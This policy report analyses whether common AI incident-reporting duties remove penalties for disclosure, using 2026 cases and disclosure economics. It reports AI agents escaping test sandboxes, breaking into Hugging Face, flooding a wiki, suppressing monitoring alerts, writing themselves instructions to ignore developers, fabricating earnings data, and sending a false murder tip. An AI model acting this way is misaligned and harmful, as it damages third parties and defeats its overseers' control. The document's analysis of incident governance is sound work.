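# Whether Mandatory Common Reporting Standards Remove Penalties for Disclosing AI Safety Incidents

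## The claim and the terms it uses

Incident reporting means telling an authority or the public when a system has failed in a way that matters for safety. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades, and lawmakers have begun to require it of companies that build artificial intelligence. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union's AI Act both require reporting, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The usual argument for these duties is that everyone can learn from failures. Another argument, based on competition, is that no developer loses by being honest if every developer has to report by the same rules. This claim is about how customers, courts and officials treat a company that admits a failure, and it may hold for some of them but not others.

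Suppose two developers, A and B, each run a security test on an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. In both tests, the agent gets out of its closed environment and logs in to a stranger's server. A publishes an account of what happened, while B fixes the fault and tells no one. People comparing the two companies know only about A's escape, so some of A's customers move to B, whose product is no safer.

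Events in 2026 came close to this pattern. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that Anthropic published a comprehensive report on its own models' breakouts, while Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A company may also be silent because it hasn't noticed an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A's customers cannot tell whether B is hiding its escape or never noticed it.

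### What developers report, and to whom

An *AI safety incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a clear case in which an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody had hacked the model, so this differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) has a similar scope and excludes events in which outsiders compromise the AI system.

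The laws are narrower. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require actual harm, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that none of the regulations it compares defines the word "incident" by itself. The laws therefore leave out most *near misses*, events that could have become incidents but did not. For example, a developer might discover that a supposedly sealed test environment had internet access for a week, though the agent inside never used it.

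A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its threshold by computing power and sometimes by revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's threshold is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties.

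A *common reporting standard* is one set of definitions, deadlines and report contents that binds every covered developer. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which applies to all frontier developers in its scope, is part of one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that report contents should be standardised because inconsistent data cannot support statistics about AI harm.

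Reports also differ in who can read them. A *public report* names the company and is open to anyone, such as the technical report OpenAI published on the Hugging Face intrusion. A *confidential report* goes to an authority, which does not publish it under the company's name. New York's incident reports will be confidential because the state has exempted them from its public records law.

### The level-playing-field argument

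In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer that discloses an incident loses business partly because its rivals do not disclose theirs. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to go first, and competition erodes candour even in companies whose staff believe in it. No company can solve this problem by resolving to be honest, because its rivals profit from its honesty. A law that binds all of them can solve it. When its rivals must report too, they no longer win customers by staying silent, and a developer can report without losing customers to them.

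Anthropic (2025) made this case when it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the bill became law. It wrote that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional." Its argument covered disclosure in general, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments as well as incident reports, so applying it to incidents alone is a small extension. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. By its own account, the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, so the bill would add little to its costs while binding any rival inclined to do less.

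Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, reasoned in a similar way. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from his office, described the bill as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law "to establish a level playing field". Most of the supporters it quoted had other reasons, chiefly that the public needs to know about the risks. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if Anthropic could work this way while profitable and growing fast, the other large companies could too. His remark is in slight tension with the endorsement, because a company that discloses voluntarily and still prospers cannot be suffering ruinous harm from disclosure, at least not from the kind it had made by 2025.

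A more ambitious version of the claim is that common rules make candour an advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, predicted a "race to the top", and its recommendations shaped SB 53. Once companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, it is easy to see which companies fall short, and those that meet the standard can prove it, which may also reduce their exposure to lawsuits. In the trade-press article *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, adds that hidden breaches tend to surface eventually and often hurt responsible companies too when they do.

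### Four parts of the disclosure penalty

The *disclosure penalty* is the loss a developer suffers because it revealed an incident, beyond the loss the incident would have caused if nobody had revealed it. The penalty includes a contract A loses because a customer read its account, but not the time A's engineers spend sealing its test environment, since B spends that time too.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A's account costs it $10 million while B stays silent, but would have cost it $4 million had B published its own account on the same day. The $6 million difference is the penalty for *being singled out*, which exists only because rivals with similar incidents stay silent. It includes losses from a customer who leaves A for B, not knowing that B had the same escape, and from an investigator who pursues A only because A's is the one name they have. The other $4 million would remain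 even if everyone disclosed, and it has three sources: what audiences infer from the incident, legal use of the report, and official retaliation.

Customers, investors and insurers *infer* something from the incident itself. They learn that A's containment failed, and they will still know it after reading that B's failed as well. They may think less badly of A once the failure looks normal for the industry, or they may decide to buy less from everybody. Much depends on what else they can see:

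- *Unravelling* is the process by which people come to read silence as bad news, so that nearly everyone discloses voluntarily. When restaurants with the best hygiene grades post them in the window, diners grow suspicious of bare windows, and restaurants with the next-best grade post theirs too. If this happened with AI incidents, B would gain little from keeping quiet even without a law.
- An *exposure measure* is the amount of use (miles, hours, tasks) by which one divides an incident count to get a rate. A self-driving fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a fifth of the crash rate of a fleet with 10 crashes in one million, though its raw count is twice as high.
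- A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its test agents cannot reach the internet and support this with network records and the results of attempted escapes. Readers can then check a later incident against the argument, which will not always help the developer.

*Legal use* of the report is a different kind of penalty because it depends on what the document contains. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information helps prevent the next incident but could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, thinks the effect begins before any report exists. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor attributes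 companies' reluctance to contribute to the database partly to discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit demand the other's records. As a result, the companies best able to explain a failure are the most reluctant to write the explanation down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence of the same behavior in cyber insurance, where companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence.

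Lawmakers have two main tools against this. An *evidentiary privilege* keeps a document from being demanded or used in court, as lawyer-client privilege does for confidential conversations. The plaintiff can still sue and prove the case by other means. A *safe harbour* reduces or removes liability or punishment for those who report as required. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the example of European aviation law, which combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. Safe harbours usually carry conditions. In the version that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes, the company must find the violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, and some serious or bad-faith cases get no protection.

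*Official retaliation* covers what officials do to a company because it came forward: investigations, subpoenas, public threats, orders to stop work. The officials would call it enforcement, and this report uses the term without judging who is right. In August 2026 fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, quotes OpenAI's post about the incident when listing the records the company must preserve and when asking it to stop a type of test. A single letter can thus combine legal use and official retaliation. Some official pressure encourages disclosure instead. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of a White House task force warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with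 a 120-day clock* (2026). Such a threat gives B a reason to disclose because it could be punished for waiting.

A common duty to report directly addresses the penalty of being singled out, because that penalty arises when rivals stay silent. It does not directly affect the other penalties. Even if B also reports, A's containment still needs repair, a plaintiff can still use A's report, and an attorney general can still pursue A. The duty could raise or lower these penalties indirectly. A shared standard might help A show that it behaved as a careful company should, or it might force A to create a damaging record that it would otherwise never have written.

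Even the penalty of being singled out is removed only for incidents that the reporting duty covers. Zaheed Kara notes in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's reporting threshold. A developer with an identical incident could therefore lawfully have said nothing. Companies may also disobey the duty. The California working group cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. If reports are confidential, a company that also discloses publicly can still be singled out. For example, if A and B file the same confidential report but only A also tells the public, customers still know only of A's escape.

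### Four positions on a common duty

One view is that a common reporting duty is enough to remove the penalties for disclosing incidents. Anthropic and Wiener's office come closest to this view, although neither claimed that a mandate removes every penalty. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, extends the argument to lawsuits, saying that companies can cite their participation in industry-wide monitoring as proof of reasonable care.

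Others think mandatory reporting will produce candid reports only if it comes with legal protection. Kara wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, and recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. McGregor calls for "blameless incident reporting" modelled on aviation, and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where the politics are easier. The idea predates the 2026 incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 IAPS paper, proposed liability safe harbours to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose.

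Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, doubts that reporting should be mandatory. He warns that overly broad requirements could burden developers and yield information of little value, and that mandatory reports could expose companies to litigation if someone later uses the data against them. On this view, a common reporting duty may spread the disclosure penalty to every company instead of removing it.

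Finally, some think the consequences are deserved and should stay. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who led the fifteen states, said in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had managed its test badly and then been vague about it in public. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law, as his office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The fifteen attorneys general are Republicans, but California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Plaintiffs have a similar stake, since they need the record to prove what a company knew. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) regards liability for severe harms,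 "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other duties in a proposed framework for frontier AI.

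## What followed when AI developers' incidents became public in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in October Anthropic revealed that its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Officials, plaintiffs and the press reacted to both cases. Some objected to what the agents did, some to how long the company took to notice or report it, and some to what they thought the company was still hiding. The disclosure penalty includes only the losses a company could have avoided by keeping quiet.

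### Hugging Face announced the intrusion first

In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face told its users on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which AI model had driven it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

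According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool alerted its staff on 19 July to unusual activity connected with a cybersecurity test, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

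OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day after it recognised the agents as its own, but eight days after the intrusion ended and five days after the victim's announcement. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened.

OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long, because the intrusion was already public and the victim, Hugging Face, had evidence that led to OpenAI. By 20 July the company could either name itself or wait for someone else to do it. Much of what happened to OpenAI afterwards would have happened either way, so it resulted from the incident and not from the disclosure. Coming forward may even have helped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a quotation for the company's announcement,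 and he might have been less generous if Hugging Face had had to make the accusation itself.

### Demands for more detail

Early critics said OpenAI had disclosed too little. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, and that AI executives were calling for a fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report, and on 28 July it disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

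Congress also reacted quickly. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the intrusion as an example. The bill would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their systems, so OpenAI's rivals would also bear the cost of complying.

In a letter that became public at the start of August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The demand does not punish anyone yet, but it makes destroying evidence riskier for the company and signals that a lawsuit may follow. A fuller announcement might have spared OpenAI the complaint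 that it was vague, but not the objection to the test itself.

OpenAI could not control how officials retold the account it published. OpenAI said that the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. A week later, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July.

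On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research organisations, published an analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the outside analysis to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. That is a short time to check a company's account of several months of agent activity, though few companies let outsiders do so at all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

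OpenAI's own report contained facts that its July announcement had left out:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to Hugging Face began.

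OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face could not have discovered any of this from its own logs. Any loss to OpenAI from these admissions is therefore much closer to a true disclosure penalty than any loss from its name becoming known.

### The wiki episode and OpenAI's reporting framework

On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

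OpenAI explained that the Hugging Face intrusion had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki posts had looked like a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that a spokesperson also said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. In this case, critics objected to OpenAI's silence, and the incident came out because its agents had left the evidence on a public website. An incident is less likely to come out this way if a developer's agents misbehave entirely inside its own network.

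The framework appeared on 16 September, along with reports on six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, so OpenAI took about eleven months to disclose it.

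Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure when unsure how significant an incident is, and that employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. It may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. But security and legal obligations can delay the details, and complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slowest track. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably go on that track, so the six-day and twelve-day targets would not apply to the kind of case outsiders most want to hear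 about quickly.

The criteria also depend on OpenAI's own judgement of what is worth reporting. The company said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework had explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI had made a similar claim earlier that month. The Next Web qualified that claim by noting that the company had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, although reports under that code go to authorities and not to the public.

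The six reports would be a better test of the disclosure penalty than the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI could have kept most of them private. But within two weeks the company faced a lawsuit and a subpoena over Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell whether the six reports had any effect of their own.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September a public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' unauthorised access to Hugging Face and that responding to the incident diverted LASST's work and resources. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission or causing others to do so. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an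 order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. A 2025 California law helps the group because it prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

LASST is trying to punish OpenAI for the incident rather than for disclosing it. Its claims, as Lotz describes them, concern how OpenAI tested its agents, and it would have had the same grievance if Hugging Face had identified the culprit.

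California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office added that it was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials told investigators the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

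Bonta is asking for an order to stop the practices, repayment of the money people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant the court holds responsible. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an Associated Press story. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger total. Losing profits or having to change how it tests models would probably hurt OpenAI more.

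Most of the suit concerns the incident and alleged concealment. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), published by the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public, including by contradicting its own safety assurances. A company could face those claims even if it had never published an incident report.

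However, some of Bonta's material came from OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that he cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a November research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI officials also gave the state the figure of 80 during the investigation. Bonta alleges that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the intrusion that its agents had escaped, and OpenAI's August report had given dates for several such signs. Without these disclosures he would still have had a case about Hugging Face, but probably a weaker one. That difference is a disclosure penalty, though nobody can measure it while the suit is only weeks old. Part of it may instead be a penalty for withholding other records, since Bonta might not have sued a company that he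 thought was cooperating.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out" the company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent review and the new framework as evidence of its openness, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

OpenAI's main rival had disclosed its own incidents twice by November, and Bonta still chose to sue OpenAI, so rivals' silence does not explain why he singled it out. He may have had good reasons, such as the severity of the intrusion or the dispute over the subpoenas. Either way, the state did not need more reports from other companies to know that they had similar problems, so requiring those reports would not obviously have protected OpenAI.

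### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic started looking for incidents because of OpenAI's. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for signs that models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and on 30 July it announced three incidents at outside organisations, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting an initial eight weeks, with a possible extension, compared with METR's six days at OpenAI.

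The July review did not find the visa applications or the police tip. It may have examined the wrong tests, since the tip came from one in which the model was supposed to use live websites.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It had been inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote in the tip form that it had seen someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions*.

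The visa applications went through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic found both problems in late September. It notified the Philadelphia police on Wednesday, October 7, the State Department on Thursday, and the White House task force on AI on Friday. It published its report that Friday evening. The police had not known about the tip. They searched their records and found it marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report did not name the State Department, and the public learned of the visa applications from a department official.

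Philadelphia police were angry that an Anthropic AI model had sent them a fake murder tip and that the company took two months to report it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

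The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic was unaware of it for most of that time. If the company found the tip on or after 21 September, it took at least nine weeks to discover it and at most 16 days to tell the police. Hoefer observes that the episode involves several different intervals. A company can decide to report an incident sooner after discovering it, but it can discover incidents sooner only by monitoring its agents better. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would have affected only the last two weeks or so.

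### The White House response

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, was only days old when it issued its 9 October statement, which was its first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. The task force's leaders called the model's activity an "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told Anthropic that they expected it to be fully transparent with the public and everyone affected, and that it must immediately provide remediation services to the affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed.

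The rest of the statement required all companies developing advanced AI to disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement, a process the leaders called "not optional". They described it as a national security obligation and referred to a memorandum of understanding that the government had signed with the leading developers. Curi and colleagues note that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name, and that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the new requirements or penalise a company that ignored them. Officials began designing a reporting process the following week.

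The leaders appeared to be responding to the incident and to delay. They complained about misuse of government systems, warned against late notification and asked for more disclosure. The text contains no criticism of Anthropic for coming forward.

In late September, the tip was sitting in a spam folder and the visa applications had gone nowhere. Neither agency had noticed anything, and quite possibly neither ever would have. If Anthropic had said nothing, it would probably have avoided the police statement, the White House rebuke and the headlines about a fake murder tip. These all count towards its disclosure penalty, even though the officials were angry about something other than the disclosure itself. A developer deciding whether to report an old incident cares about what will happen if it does, so an official who scolds it for reporting late still makes reporting worse for the developer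 than silence.

The penalty seems to have been fairly small. The task force announced no fine or investigation on 9 October. It also imposed the new obligation on Anthropic's rivals, which is roughly what the level-playing-field argument recommends. But a duty with no stated penalty does little to deter a company tempted to hide a similar incident. The threat against "delayed notification" could even make things worse for a company that has already waited too long, because it can now be punished for reporting late but avoids punishment if it stays silent and nobody finds out.

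### Customers and investors

The reports of these two cases do not show that either company lost customers, contracts or value because it disclosed an incident. This is only weak evidence that no such losses occurred, because customers can choose another supplier without announcing it.

Anthropic's valuation would be difficult to use as a measure. Its shares were not yet trading, so there was no daily price that might have fallen on 9 October. Around 27 October, less than three weeks after its disclosures, the company filed a Form S-1, which companies must submit before selling shares to the American public. An S-1 has to describe the risks investors face, and Anthropic's would be expected to mention the behaviour of its models. But a description of what could go wrong would not measure how much business the company had lost because of the October disclosures. The filing does show that the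 disclosures did not stop Anthropic from seeking a public listing.

Both companies did suffer visible setbacks, but these came from the incidents rather than from disclosing them. OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened its systems, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the intrusion. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

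### Why the two cases cannot isolate a disclosure penalty

OpenAI, which spoke only after its victim had, faced two lawsuits, while Anthropic, which volunteered its incidents, received a rebuke. The cases differ in too many other ways to conclude from this that officials reward candour.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's October disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on outsiders | Intrusion into production systems, with private code and credentials taken | 20 incomplete visa applications, none processed, and one police tip marked as spam |
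| Who revealed it | Hugging Face, five days before OpenAI | Anthropic, with some details from officials |
| Time from event to recognition | About a week after the intrusion ended | At least nine weeks for the tip, about four months for the first visa application |
| Time from recognition to public disclosure | One day | Roughly one and a half to two and a half weeks |
| Main official response | Letter from 15 states, subpoenas, California lawsuit | Police criticism, White House statement |

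The most important difference is harm. Prosecutors would probably treat breaking into a company's servers more harshly than sending it a bad form, whoever revealed it. Victims also notice and investigate large intrusions, while hardly anyone investigates spam, so the incidents that outsiders reveal will tend to be worse than those only the developer knows about. Comparing the two groups would make voluntary disclosure look safer than it is, because the developers who volunteered would have had milder incidents.

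OpenAI also had a different history with the states. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June, before the intrusion, and by November at least eight states were suing over harm they attributed to ChatGPT. Officials who already distrusted the company may have reacted more strongly to the Hugging Face intrusion than they would have to the same incident at another company. Anthropic's disclosures came later in the year, after the public had heard about several rogue agents and just after the White House had set up a body that needed work to do.

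Measuring the penalty would require comparing developers that had similar incidents, some of which disclosed them and some of which did not. Anthropic's three July incidents and the three companies that Google's Gemini hacked are a closer match than anything in the table, since Anthropic published its account and Google waited until a newspaper asked. Even that pair would leave out the companies that matter most to the argument, the unknown number that kept quiet and were never caught. Lotz notes that in late September there were reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, and the public had read detailed accounts of perhaps a few dozen.

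## How silence is read with and without a reporting duty

When a developer discloses an incident, customers compare it with rivals that have disclosed nothing, so its losses depend partly on how they interpret the rivals' silence. The developer can lose a lot if customers take silence as a sign of safety, but loses little if they suspect the silent companies of hiding something just as bad. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modelling sellers who know the quality of their goods or managers who know the value of their firms. These models help show who gains and loses when disclosure becomes compulsory.

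### How unravelling works

Unravelling can happen without any law. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague on it, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should presume that an unlabelled box is empty.

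Sellers can work this out too, so they label their boxes with the true number. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist that sells to each buyer only once, and showed that even this seller does best by telling the whole truth.

With many sellers, disclosure can spread in rounds. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes by Smith, illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The others average 2.9, so anyone judging a silent student will guess 2.9, and every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, so students between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. This continues until only students at the very bottom have no reason to reveal their grades.

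Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

In a market like this, a developer that hid its agent's escape would gain nothing, because customers would assume the worst about its tests until it published the truth. Grossman concludes that when disclosure costs nothing, the government has no reason to require it. A broad duty could even do harm, because buyers who had bad luck would sue, claiming that the seller had left out something important, and sellers would protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers could no longer find the facts that mattered.

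Grossman urges "extreme caution" about this policy conclusion because the result fails when disclosure is costly, and adds in a footnote that a duty to disclose may help buyers who don't know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that certifying the absence of each would be expensive, so it is cheaper to make the seller disclose the known ones. AI incidents are more like defects in a house than apples in a box. No customer would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents had taken over a German wiki, or Anthropic whether its model had applied for visas.

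### Why some companies stay silent anyway

One explanation is that disclosure is costly. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, and which Smith sets out, every firm that discloses pays a cost *c*. It discloses only if its quality exceeds the value people put on a silent firm by at least that much. The lowest quality at which a firm discloses, *T*, therefore satisfies

*T* − *c* = average quality of firms below *T*.

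Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average below *T* is then *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs 0.2, developers below 0.4 stay silent, and people value a silent developer at 0.2. A developer with quality 0.35 could prove it, but disclosing would leave it with only 0.15, less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

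For an AI developer, much of *c* is the risk that plaintiffs or officials will use the report against it. A duty to report imposes *c* on the silent 40% as well, without lowering it, and on average they would have nothing left. If legal protection cut *c* from 0.2 to 0.1, the silent share would fall from 40% to 20% without any duty to report.

The model probably makes this look too easy. Smith mentions a common criticism, that the cost in the model is the same for every firm, whatever its quality. Developers with the worst incidents would probably face the largest lawsuits, and the public most needs to hear from those developers.

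Managers may also withhold information when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that some managers have no information and cannot prove this. Investors who hear nothing then cannot tell whether managers lack knowledge or have bad news (Jung and Kwon, 1988, *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*). Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for managers who know nothing, so only some of the information is disclosed. Milgrom had ruled this out by assuming that the buyer could check a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

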